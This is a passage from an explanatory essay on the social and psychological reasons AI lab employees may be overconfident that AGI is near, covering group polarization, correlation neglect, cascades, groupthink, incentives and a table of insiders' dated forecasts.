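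A programmer who misjudges her own speed could still be right about when AGI will arrive. But daily use is the private evidence that most lab employees have, since few of them watch training runs or prove theorems. The experiment shows that people can form vivid impressions from such use, sincerely believe them, and be wrong about something as simple as whether a task took more time or less.

Alpöge's account of working with Claude was more rapturous than anything in the staff surveys. He wrote that near the end Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled". But he also released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed that the code proved the hypothesis.

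## How discussion within a group strengthens a belief

Most lab employees hear about training runs and proofs from colleagues, then discuss them with other colleagues who heard the same news. Psychologists and economists have found several ways this kind of talk can make people more confident in a belief than their evidence warrants. They have studied schoolboys, voters, juries and paid volunteers, but nobody has published such an experiment from inside a frontier lab. Whether the findings apply there depends on how closely a lab resembles the groups in the experiments.

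### Group polarization

In an experiment published in 1969, the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students discuss Americans and the French president, Charles de Gaulle. The students were 140 secondary-school boys, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. They began with a good opinion of de Gaulle and a poor opinion of Americans, and discussion strengthened both opinions (Brauer et al., 1995).

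In *Extremism and Social Learning* (2007), Glaeser and Sunstein review experiments on group discussion and conclude that a group's median opinion beforehand best predicts which way the group will move. Psychologists had earlier thought that discussion simply made people more willing to take risks. That idea failed when Taiwanese volunteers became more cautious after discussing many of the questions that had made Americans more daring.

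*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment on political discussion with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives were more conservative. Members of the same group also disagreed less with one another.

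Groups have polarized over obscure facts, such as how far below sea level Sodom lies, as well as over political questions like those above. This is relevant because the date of AGI is a factual question. Some juries have also awarded higher damages than any of their jurors favored before deliberating.

Psychologists have two main explanations for this. One is that members of a group that leans one way mostly know arguments for that side, so what they learn from each other is real but drawn from a lopsided sample. An engineer might walk into a meeting with three reasons to expect AGI by 2030 and one reason to doubt it, and walk out with ten reasons to expect it and two to doubt it.

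The other explanation is that people compare themselves with those around them. Suppose the engineer sees herself as taking AGI more seriously than most people do. Among her college friends, expecting it by 2035 made her stand out. At the lab, 2035 is a common estimate, so she moves hers to 2031 and stands out again, although she has learned nothing new about AI. This helps explain why people shift their views even when they hear only others' conclusions, not their reasons.

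A group can also be right to adopt a more extreme view after a discussion. Suppose three engineers start from a public forecast that AGI will arrive in 2040, and each has run a different experiment. Taken alone, one result suggests no change, another that AGI will come 10 years earlier, and the third that it will come 20 years earlier. Each engineer gives the forecast four times as much weight as her own result, so they expect AGI in 2040, 2038 and 2036. When they pool their results, the forecast still has a weight of four and each experiment has a weight of one. The best estimate is now about 4.3 years before 2040 (30 / 7), which is earlier than any of them expected before the discussion.

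These numbers are adapted from an example by Glaeser and Sunstein. They show that such a group becomes more accurate as well as more extreme, provided its members have independent information. Polarization at a lab would therefore not prove that its staff were fooling themselves.

Labs probably meet the main condition for polarization, a shared leaning, because of whom they hire. Which way discussion would push them is less clear, because a predicted date has no natural midpoint, unlike an opinion for or against civil unions. Half of OpenAI's staff once bet on AGI within 15 years. Discussion should have moved the staff to earlier dates if they saw themselves as people who expected AGI unusually soon, but it might not have moved them at all if they saw themselves as evenly split.

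### Counting one demonstration five times

Pooling opinions can mislead colleagues when those opinions came from the same source. Suppose an engineer gives AGI by 2030 a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She misses a successful demonstration of a new model. Success was twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't, so hearing about it should double her odds to 1 to 2, or 33 percent.

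Over the next day, five colleagues each tell her how impressed they were. If she treats their reactions as five independent signals, she doubles her odds five times:

1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 89 percent. Because of a mistake known as correlation neglect, she now thinks AGI by 2030 is very likely, when the evidence should have left her thinking it was unlikely.

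Five reactions can still be somewhat better evidence than one. If she suspects that one colleague is easily impressed, the other four reactions help her judge what happened at the demonstration. But she can't learn from them whether the demonstration was typical of the model, because all five colleagues watched the same one.

Glaeser and Sunstein build this mistake into a mathematical model. Their "Credulous Bayesians" follow the rules of probability but underestimate how much of what they hear comes from a common source. In the example of the 2040 forecast, suppose that *n* engineers have all seen the same experiment, which on its own suggests that AGI will come 10 years earlier. Talking to one another adds no evidence, so they should all expect AGI in 2038 however many they are. If they mistake the experiment for *n* separate ones, they bring the date forward from 2040 by 10*n* / (*n* +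 4) years.

The table also shows how far off they would typically be, assuming a typical error (standard deviation) of 5 years for the public forecast and 10 years for the experiment.

| Engineers | Date they settle on | Error they expect | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2038 | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 3 | about 2036 | 3.8 years | 5.2 years |
| 20 | about 2032 | 2.0 years | 8.4 years |

Someone who ignored the experiment and kept the public forecast would typically be off by 5 years. Three credulous engineers are off by slightly more, and twenty are off by much more while feeling far more certain. In the model, larger groups are less accurate only if people are credulous enough and have enough of their errors in common. When people have separate information, or properly account for the overlap in what they know, more discussion improves accuracy.

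*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many participants double-counted overlapping information, even though they had money at stake. Participants guessed a number, such as how many items an imaginary container held, from the estimates of four computers. One group saw the four estimates separately, while the other saw computer A's estimate and three reports that each averaged A's estimate with that of another computer. Participants in the second group could undo the averaging to recover all four estimates, but anyone who took the reports at face value would give A's estimate far too much weight.

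In one round of a later version, the true number was −23 and the four estimates were 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. Volunteers who saw the estimates separately gave a median answer of 75. The overlapping reports averaged 442 because they all included the 810, and volunteers who saw those reports gave a median answer of 208.5.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each person on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. In the main experiment, with 47 people in each group, the median was 0.05 for separate estimates and 0.68 for overlapping ones. Tripling the payments barely changed the second median, to 0.65, and people did not improve over ten rounds. Roughly one person in six, however, corrected for the overlap almost perfectly. If the engineer who missed the demonstration made the median error, she would count her colleagues' reactions as 3.7 doublings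 instead of five and end up at about 77 percent.

AI researchers are better at probability than most volunteers, which might protect them from this error. In a simpler version of the task, the median error disappeared, so people seem able to correct for overlap when they can see it. Overlap is harder to see at work. The volunteers could work out what each report contained, but a colleague who says "2029" over lunch rarely adds that he got the date from a podcast his whole team listened to. The answers to Conjecture's staff poll may have overlapped in a similar way, since eighteen people who have all looked up the same Metaculus forecast provide far fewer than eighteen independent opinions.

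### Following people without knowing their reasons

People can also copy one another even when they all reason correctly. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are deciding in turn whether to join the same lab. Each has a private impression of whether joining is the right choice, and such impressions are right 70 percent of the time. Ana's is good, so she joins. Ben sees this and joins too. Carla's impression is bad, but she reasons that Ana and Ben probably both had good ones, which together outweigh hers, so she joins as well. Everyone after Carla is in the same position, so their private impressions don't affect their choices either.

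Economists call this an informational cascade. The formulas in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) imply that about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong option when each person's private impression is right 70 percent of the time. If 21 such people instead shared their impressions and went with the majority, they would be right about 97 percent of the time.

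In a cascade, the tenth person to join knows that most of those before her were only following, so she is no surer than Carla was. But someone who neglects correlation grows surer with every new colleague who joins. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe a growing body of research on such "naive" learners, who overlook the redundancy in what others do and therefore imitate them too much.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on two or three people's impressions, and a little public news can reverse them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that a cascade can completely stop people from learning from others' choices, but people can still learn from a new benchmark result or a failed product.

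This makes a cascade a poor explanation of the belief that AGI is near, which has lasted at DeepMind through more than fifteen years of steady public news. Colleagues can also ask each other for their reasons, which Carla could not do. Cascades explain career moves and research bets better. When a well-known researcher changes labs, others see the move at once but may never learn whether the reason was AGI, pay or a difficult manager.

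### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term "groupthink" in 1971 to explain disastrous decisions such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. According to *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), the theory requires a cohesive group. The group may also have organizational faults: isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favored option, no methodical way of making decisions, and members with similar backgrounds and ideologies. Stress makes things worse, especially when members face a serious threat, see little hope of a better plan than the leader's, and have recently failed at something.

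Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold stereotyped views of their opponents. They put pressure on dissenters, censor themselves and think everyone agrees, while self-appointed "mindguards" keep unwelcome information from the group. Janis insisted that an investigator could diagnose groupthink only after finding practically all of these symptoms, along with the conditions that produce it and the poor decision-making that follows from it.

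Groupthink theory is much better known than the evidence for it warrants. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues acknowledged that experiments had given the theory only weak support. They did get groups to make poor decisions by making them cohesive and threatening their members' self-esteem. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. According to Aldag, the results supported two and significantly contradicted seven.

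Historical case studies have supported Janis's theory more strongly, but researchers often chose decisions that had already turned out badly. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews an unusually careful study in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten political decisions. They found that groupthink was strongly linked to faults in structure and procedure but not to cohesion, the one condition Janis considered indispensable. Another study, of the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean, found most of the conditions for groupthink but none of the symptoms. The researchers attributed the absence of symptoms mainly to methodical procedures.

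Some of Janis's conditions are easy to recognize at the labs, which have forceful founders, a shared mission and rivals to fear. Others are missing, since the labs have recently had more successes than failures and their employees can easily read outside criticism. Janis was also trying to explain how a small group under extreme stress makes a terrible decision. His theory might suit a handful of executives deciding overnight whether to release a model. He didn't intend it to explain an expectation that thousands of people have held for years, and calling that expectation "groupthink" adds little beyond the claim that insiders agree too much.

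### Mistaking a loud opinion for a common one

People can also misjudge how common a belief is. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. It asked whether scaled-up versions of existing techniques, given the data and computing power that might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents guessed, on average, that 47 percent of researchers would agree, but only 17 percent did. This was the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement.

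The respondents also underestimated support for the opposing views. Half thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems, and the average guess was at least 12 points too low. This suggests that they weren't just guessing around 50 percent for lack of any idea, which would look like a misperception whenever the true figure was low but would have been about right on this question. The researchers believed that scaling had far more support in their field than it did.

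Respondents were more accurate when predicting opinion about AGI itself. They correctly expected a split, and 57 percent thought that recent work on large models was a significant step toward AGI. The people who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.

The survey shows that specialists who read the same papers and go to the same conferences can badly misjudge one another's views. Michael and colleagues cite two philosophers' suggestion that received wisdom in a field may rest on "what most people think most people think". The survey is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google, because its 327 respondents were only about 5 percent of the researchers Michael and colleagues wanted to reach, many had found it through Twitter, and only 22 percent worked in industry. It also doesn't show whether the 17 percent were right about scaling.

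An overestimate of how many people hold a view can become accurate, because people are more likely to agree with a view when they think others do. In one experiment that Glaeser and Sunstein describe, 19 percent of people who answered alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58 percent of people who first learned that four others agreed. If lab employees overestimate how many of their colleagues expect AGI by 2030, some may start to say they expect it too, and new recruits will then hear it from more people.

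The error could be larger inside a lab than it was in NLP, because the most vocal people there include those who set salaries. It could also be smaller, because colleagues at one company talk to each other more often than researchers on different continents do. A yearly vote like OpenAI's would correct the error if staff saw the full range of answers.

### How far the labs fit

People in San Francisco's AI world have many ways to pick up each other's opinions. Colleagues go to the same parties, read the same forums and follow the same accounts online, and some of them live together. When the foundation Open Philanthropy made a large grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two of OpenAI's researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. The three later worked at a foundation, an AI company and a nonprofit. An outsider who heard similar forecasts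 from all of them might count three institutions in agreement, without knowing how much the three men had discussed the subject with each other.

Some participants in online AI safety forums charge that the apparent consensus on short timelines consists largely of people deferring to each other's impressions, which a few industry leaders shape. The charge has some merit, but deferring is often sensible. A recruit who adopts the chief scientist's date for AGI may be right to think that he knows more than she does. Deferring becomes a problem when the chief scientist notices how many smart recruits agree with him and becomes more confident as a result.

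Labs also differ from the groups in the experiments in ways that should limit these effects. The people in Boulder talked only with other people from Boulder, whereas lab employees can read skeptics and sometimes argue with them in public. Lab leaders also disagree about when AGI will arrive. The open discussion of self-improving AI that lab researchers described to Field and colleagues makes errors easier to find if doubters speak up, but harder to find if they just go along with the others.

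Engineers at AI labs also get feedback that the people in Colorado, who were never told whether they were right about affirmative action, did not. An engineer who thinks the next model will fix bugs without help finds out in a few months. This feedback should keep a group realistic about its own products, and the cautious answers in Anthropic's 2025 staff surveys suggest that it does.

Feedback works less well on forecasts of AGI. Someone who expects it by 2030 won't learn whether they were right until then, and every good result in the meantime can feel like confirmation, even if it would be equally likely if AGI were to take until 2050. Of the processes described here, correlation neglect probably inflates confidence at the labs the most, because so many people form their opinions from the same few demonstrations and charts, though the size of the effect is unknown.

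This applies equally to universities. In the Colorado experiment, discussion made groups in both cities more extreme, and members of a department where most people expect AGI to take fifty years will mostly hear reasons why it should. Ten professors who have all read the same critique of language models are no more independent than five engineers who watched the same demonstration, and some academics fear that colleagues will think they are cranks if they take near-term AGI seriously. Discussion may therefore have moved both groups away from each other, and academic opinion is not a neutral baseline for measuring how far the labs have drifted.

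Mixing the groups should help, and credulous people should benefit most. In the example with twenty engineers, suppose ten had seen one experiment and ten had seen a separate one. If they still treated every opinion as independent, their typical error would fall from 8.4 years to 6.0. If they reasoned perfectly, it would fall only from 4.5 years to 4.1.

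## Ideology and self-interest as explanations

Hiring and conversation can make a lab's staff too sure that AGI is near without anyone intending it. Some critics go further and argue that insiders hold the belief because it benefits them. The belief may give their companies authority over the future, meet a need that religion used to meet, or make them rich. If so, insiders might believe much the same thing even if AGI were a century away.

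### Two essays about the future

Sociologists of science use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a picture of the future that institutions promote until people stop seeing it as one possibility among several. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea by studying national projects such as South Korea's nuclear program. They define imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures".

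*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. It compares two essays that their chief executives published within weeks of each other in 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long. It uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording and omissions give authority to some people and not others.

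Barkett finds the same four moves in Altman's and Amodei's essays. Each man first sets himself apart from people who hype AI. Amodei criticizes AI leaders who talk like prophets, but then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Each presents AGI as the next step in a long history of progress. Altman sums up decades of competing methods and huge investments in the words "deep learning worked", which leaves out the choices people made. Each acknowledges risks but hardly changes his conclusions because of them. And each describes a future that only a few companies could build, without mentioning competitors, revenue or investors. Barkett concludes that both men present AGI as inevitable and their companies as indispensable.

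The evidence of a belief in inevitability is stronger for Altman than for Amodei. The passage Barkett relies on most in Amodei's essay is about liberal values, which Amodei thinks humanity was already moving toward, "at least as a statistical tendency". He allowed that AI itself could arrive much later than 2026. Believing that AGI is inevitable also differs from believing that it is near, since someone could be certain AGI will come and expect it in 2150. The imaginary therefore better explains why insiders think AGI will come than why they think it will come soon.

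Barkett argues that two rivals with good reasons to sound different would not have converged like this by choice alone, so their shared position must have led them to the same story. But Amodei spent years at OpenAI, so the essays are hardly independent. Barkett also examined no company outside AI. If the head of a fusion start-up made the same four moves, they would be conventions of essays by ambitious executives. An economist might call the essays signals to investors and regulators. Barkett accepts that this is partly right, but thinks the two men also create the role of humanity's steward by writing the essays, and that this role then shapes what they want.

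Barkett says his method shows what the texts do, not whether they persuade anyone. A chief executive's essay can make the official vision common knowledge among employees, but it can't show how many of them agree or how confident they are.

It isn't clear whether public statements overstate or understate what insiders believe. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes his claim that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press and express fear in private. Coxon is one person with a warning to spread, but if he is right, the published texts understate what insiders believe. To find out, a researcher would need to compare those texts with private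 messages and internal budgets.

### Faith and conspiracy

Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist who has covered AI for more than a decade, compares AGI to a conspiracy theory in MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* (October 2025). He thinks such a theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, a better future that depends on uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation, and he finds all three in talk about AGI. He calls the analogy imperfect and says he does not mean to dismiss the "jaw-dropping results" that believers have achieved.

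Heaven's main example of flexibility is the release of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. The model disappointed many enthusiasts, who then moved their predicted dates for AGI later. But a sensible forecaster would do the same after a disappointing result. Heaven also cites Jeremy Cohen, a researcher at McMaster University who studied a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the others generally concluded that every death was a suicide. Cohen sees parallels with AGI, but unlike the community's members, the enthusiasts who changed their dates at least admitted that AGI was further away than they had thought.

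Heaven also found that researchers talked about AGI as though they knew something he didn't, yet none could tell him what it was. That is a fair complaint about many conversations, but insiders can sometimes prove what they know. Alpöge soon released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as code that anyone could check, and conspiracy theorists don't usually offer that kind of evidence. The proof does not show that AGI is near, but it makes it harder to defend the philosopher Shannon Vallor's remark, quoted by Heaven, that "we really don't have any evidence" for AGI's approach.

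Other critics compare the belief to religion. *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026) likens the rivalry between AI companies to the feuds of splinter sects. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (Maréchal, 2026) describes the expected AGI as a class of sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings. Few insiders need to believe that much. An engineer can expect AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, by 2030 without thinking it will be conscious or all-knowing.

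A deeper problem with both comparisons is that they mostly concern what people believe, when how they treat evidence matters more. Any forecast of a technology that could transform the world will sound a little like prophecy. A physicist who warned in 1939 that a single bomb could destroy a city would have sounded apocalyptic, and was right. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who thinks AGI may be about five years away, told Heaven that calling this an article of faith was "completely backwards". He thinks the skeptics are the ones relying on faith.

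Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the ideas behind AGI projects to a group of movements they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope technology will radically improve or extend human life, and several give great weight to the far future. In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the push for AGI grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

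Good evidence supports part of this ancestry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a central figure in the rationalist movement, reportedly introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became one of their first big investors. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI". People who hold the ideology also seem to expect AGI early, as the futurists' forecasts in AI Impacts' collection suggest.

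These intellectual origins are a poor guide to what any particular employee thinks, however. In a guide to the paper, Globaia notes that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these movements. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative at all. It covers people who draw opposite conclusions, since Altman is building AGI and Yudkowsky wants governments to ban it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, asks how AGI became a dominant goal and what motivates people to build it. Those questions are about values, and people with very different values, such as a eugenicist and a humanitarian, could look at the same benchmark results and agree on when AGI will arrive.

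### When a date passes

People discussing failed predictions often cite a study of a flying-saucer group. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, predicted that a great flood would strike on December 21 and that aliens would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that when neither the aliens nor the flood came, committed members kept their faith and started seeking converts to reassure themselves. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they have done.

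In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before December. They had sent announcements to the press, planned a book and lectured visiting teenagers. After the prophecy failed, the group quickly fell apart, and Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she had never really expected aliens to pick her up. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends or describes the prophecy.

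The researchers also helped produce the behavior they were studying. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority. On the night the aliens failed to appear, Riecken criticized her first explanation, walked out, and came back to announce that his doubts were gone. She wrote her famous message that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood only after this.

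Kelly lists later studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions weakened the group or its recruiting. He thinks scholars overlooked this pattern partly because groups that survive are easier to find than groups that disappear. His evidence is still consistent with part of Festinger's idea. Members held on to the new explanation for several days, and Martin and her two main followers gave up the date but went on believing in messages from space for years.

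A critic who expects AI researchers to double down after a failed forecast therefore can't cite Martin's group as evidence. A particular date for AGI is like the group's prediction of a flood, while the expectation that AGI will come eventually is like their belief in aliens and can survive any number of missed dates.

Checking how far someone's probability of AGI has fallen is a fairer test than asking whether they still believe it is near. Suppose an engineer starts 2027 with an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive within five years, with each year equally likely, and a 20 percent chance that it won't arrive until after 2050. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, only one of the five early years is left. That year holds 16 of her original 80 percentage points (80 × 1/5), while the late scenario keeps all 20. Her chance of AGI by the end of 2031 should therefore have fallen to 44 percent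 (16 / 36), so she can still think it may come soon but should no longer be confident that it will.

If she instead gives AGI an 80 percent chance in the *next* five years, she is treating four years of failure as no evidence. Her belief would then be resistant to failed predictions, unless something else in those years gave her new grounds for confidence. A critic should ask whether she said beforehand that this new evidence would count. She would avoid the test altogether if she redefined AGI as, in Brockman's phrase, a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

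### Shares, recruits and standing

Employees who own shares in an AI lab benefit financially when investors believe that AGI is near. SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Maréchal reports that a major part of its pitch to investors depended on the claim that the industry is about to create AGI or superintelligence. Three months after the sale, the company was worth more than $2 trillion.

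Recruitment creates a more precise incentive. A senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. The executive said that if it were further off, the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm that pays mathematicians very well, and if it were closer, there would be no point in joining. A date chosen this way would move back by a year every year. Some lab leaders' dates may have done that, but Hassabis's latest estimate is close to the date implied by the twenty-year plan DeepMind's founders had in 2010.

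Status is another motive, even for people who own no shares. Vallor told Heaven that it is very flattering to imagine oneself "giving birth to machine gods". Krueger said many people think whoever gets to AGI first could basically take over the world.

Shares give employees a reason to *say* that AGI is near, but less obviously a reason to believe it. An employee profits from other people's belief, and if she privately thinks they are wrong, she should sell while the price is high. Employees of failing companies often keep their shares. Enron's staff had on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its stock, and most never moved the money, though they could have at nearly any time. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns still held 30 percent of its stock on its last day. Employees at both companies lost their savings along with their jobs.

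These figures come from Roland Bénabou (2013), *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets*, which also describes an experiment by Guy Mayraz. Mayraz assigned some participants to be buyers and others to be sellers at a future price. Their predictions of the price varied with what they stood to gain, even though he paid them for accuracy. Bénabou also reports that managers who packaged mortgages for investors were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, despite the managers' inside knowledge.

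### When denial spreads

Bénabou's model explains when this kind of self-deception spreads through a group. Everyone in the group works on a joint project and sees the same news about its prospects. If the news is bad, each person can either accept it and stop working on the project, or deny it and carry on. While they wait for the outcome, people enjoy hopeful expectations and suffer from gloomy ones, which gives them a reason to deny bad news. But if they deny it, they waste effort on a failing project and may do harm.

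How much bad news hurts a member depends on how her colleagues respond to it. Suppose each member gains 10 units if the project succeeds but loses 5 if they all persist with it after bad news. One fifth of that result comes from a member's own work and four fifths from her colleagues'. She loses 1 unit by working, good news was 90 percent likely at the start, and each unit she looks forward to or dreads changes her present feeling by 0.18 units. The table shows her choice after bad news.

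| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| What their actions bring her | 0, because they stop | A loss of 4, because they carry on |
| Comfort she gets from denial | 1.98 | 2.43 |
| Cost of denial to her | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Her best choice | Accept the news | Deny it |

These numbers are illustrative, but they follow Bénabou's equations. The truth is more painful for her to admit if her colleagues are in denial, because then the project is failing and they are making it worse. If they are realists, she only has to admit that the project is over. Either realism or denial can sustain itself in the same group with the same facts. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

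The effect reverses when colleagues' misplaced optimism helps an employee. Their denial then makes her less likely to deny the bad news herself. For example, a bank that keeps making safe loans during a mild recession still earns money from them, so she can face the truth more easily when her coworkers ignore the bad news and keep working. Bénabou regards this kind of optimism as useful morale.

Whether denial spreads through a lab depends on what the bad news is and how much an employee is harmed when her colleagues ignore it. Suppose the news is that AGI is decades away. At a small research lab, colleagues who refuse to accept this will still publish useful work and build products that people pay for. Their optimism does her little harm, so it shouldn't spread denial. It becomes more dangerous once the company has made commitments that it can't meet without enormous growth. In 2025 OpenAI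 and Nvidia announced a partnership worth up to $100 billion to supply at least 10 gigawatts of computing. If growth on that scale depends on AGI arriving soon, colleagues who ignore bad news could ruin the company and the value of her shares. Bénabou expects denial to spread more easily in organizations as they grow, and the labs have been moving in that direction.

Bénabou also finds that denial spreads more easily among people who cannot easily leave. AI engineers can usually find another job within weeks, which should make it easier for them to face the facts, but shares they cannot yet sell make it harder. Beliefs mostly spread from managers to workers, because a manager's delusions can put workers out of a job, while workers' delusions do the manager little harm. A lab whose founder decides how many billions to spend fits this description well. Once people have committed themselves,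 they may refuse to listen to a colleague with bad news, so he recommends protecting dissenters before anyone needs to dissent.

If the bad news is that AGI is near and very dangerous, colleagues who deny the danger will hurry, and nobody can escape the consequences by changing jobs. This is the clearest example of contagious denial, but it leads staff to underestimate the danger rather than exaggerate how soon AGI will arrive. An employee who fears AGI would be comforted by the thought that it is 40 years away. Wishful thinking could explain short timelines among people who look forward to AGI, but it should produce long timelines among those who dread it.

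Bénabou's model shows what can happen, and he wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole company. Judging how far the model applies to lab employees requires knowing how much they hope for or fear AGI.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even a complete explanation of why insiders believe AGI is near would not show that they are wrong, but a motive does affect how strongly their statements count as evidence. Suppose an investor gives AGI by 2030 a 30 percent chance, and an executive with a fortune in shares tells her it is coming. If he would say so 95 percent of the time when it was true and 90 percent of the time when it was false, her estimate should rise only to 31 percent. If a disinterested expert would say so equally often when it was true but only 30 percent of the time when it was false, the expert's statement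 should raise her estimate from 30 to 58 percent.

If an executive has something to sell, his prediction of AGI is nearly worthless as evidence, and a listener is left with the evidence she already had. It would also be a mistake for her to lower her estimate of the chance that AGI is near because of his motive, unless he were more likely to predict AGI when it wasn't coming than when it was.

A belief can also become true because it was useful. Barkett draws on research into how promises about a technology attract the money and talent that help fulfill them. If nobody had believed in AGI in 2015, nobody would have paid for the computers that later models needed. The founders may have had only weak evidence for their belief at the time, but the belief may still have helped produce stronger evidence later.

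Money can hardly explain why those founders first believed in AGI. DeepMind's founders were risking their reputations, and Legg told MIT Technology Review that they met with "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling" at conferences in 2010. Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, thought the idea was loony. Ben Goertzel, who used Legg's suggestion as the title of his book on AGI, had already had a start-up fail. He now jokes that grandmothers recommend working on AGI as a way to get a job.

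Early believers' persistence through years of mockery is a strong reply to the charge of greed but a weak reply to the charge of ideology, because people who persist like this may have either unusually good evidence or unusually strong faith. A small circle of believers can also give its members plenty of status while the rest of the profession laughs at them. Accounts of such people are also subject to survivorship bias, since journalists interview the few visionaries whose fields took off and seldom the many whose fields did not.

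Some believers act against their financial interests. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups, and Krueger, who has no AGI to sell, wants the work to stop immediately. According to Solnit, some people suggested that Coxon's warning was itself a publicity stunt, on the theory that destructive power makes a product exciting. Fear may help sales, but if an executive's enthusiasm and an employee's resignation both count as marketing, nothing an insider does could contradict that explanation. Heaven found the same fault in belief in AGI.

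Skeptics also have something to lose. Gebru leads an institute that campaigns against the pursuit of AGI, and a professor who has spent 20 years explaining why language models can't reason could lose standing if it turned out that they can. Most skeptics have far less money at stake than an early employee of OpenAI, so an investor has more reason to discount the employee's forecast than the professor's. But reputation is also a stake, and unlike shares, it can't be sold when the evidence turns against its owner.

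## How insiders' forecasts have turned out

Anyone can check a dated forecast against events, whatever its author stood to gain by making it. Some of the insiders' forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, such as a certain kind of research, and others are about how much it will be used, such as how much of the world's code it will write. Forecasts of AGI itself are the hardest to score, because there is no agreement on who decides whether it has arrived.

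| Forecast | Kind | Made | Outcome by December 2026 | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind: human-level AGI has a "mean of 2028", later restated as even odds by 2028 | AGI | December 2011, October 2023 | Still open | Nobody yet |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI: "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" | AGI | January 2025 | Still open, with no date given | Disputed: OpenAI's president thinks AGI is here, Hassabis does not |
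| Anthropic: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | AGI | March 2025 | Still open, partly met | No agreed judge |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: "three to six months, where AI is writing 90% of the code" | Use | March 2025 | Missed, then met late at Anthropic | Outside researchers and journalists for the miss, Anthropic for the later success |
| Altman: OpenAI could plausibly have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 | Capability | October 2025 | Met | OpenAI, by its own definition |

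### Ninety percent of the code

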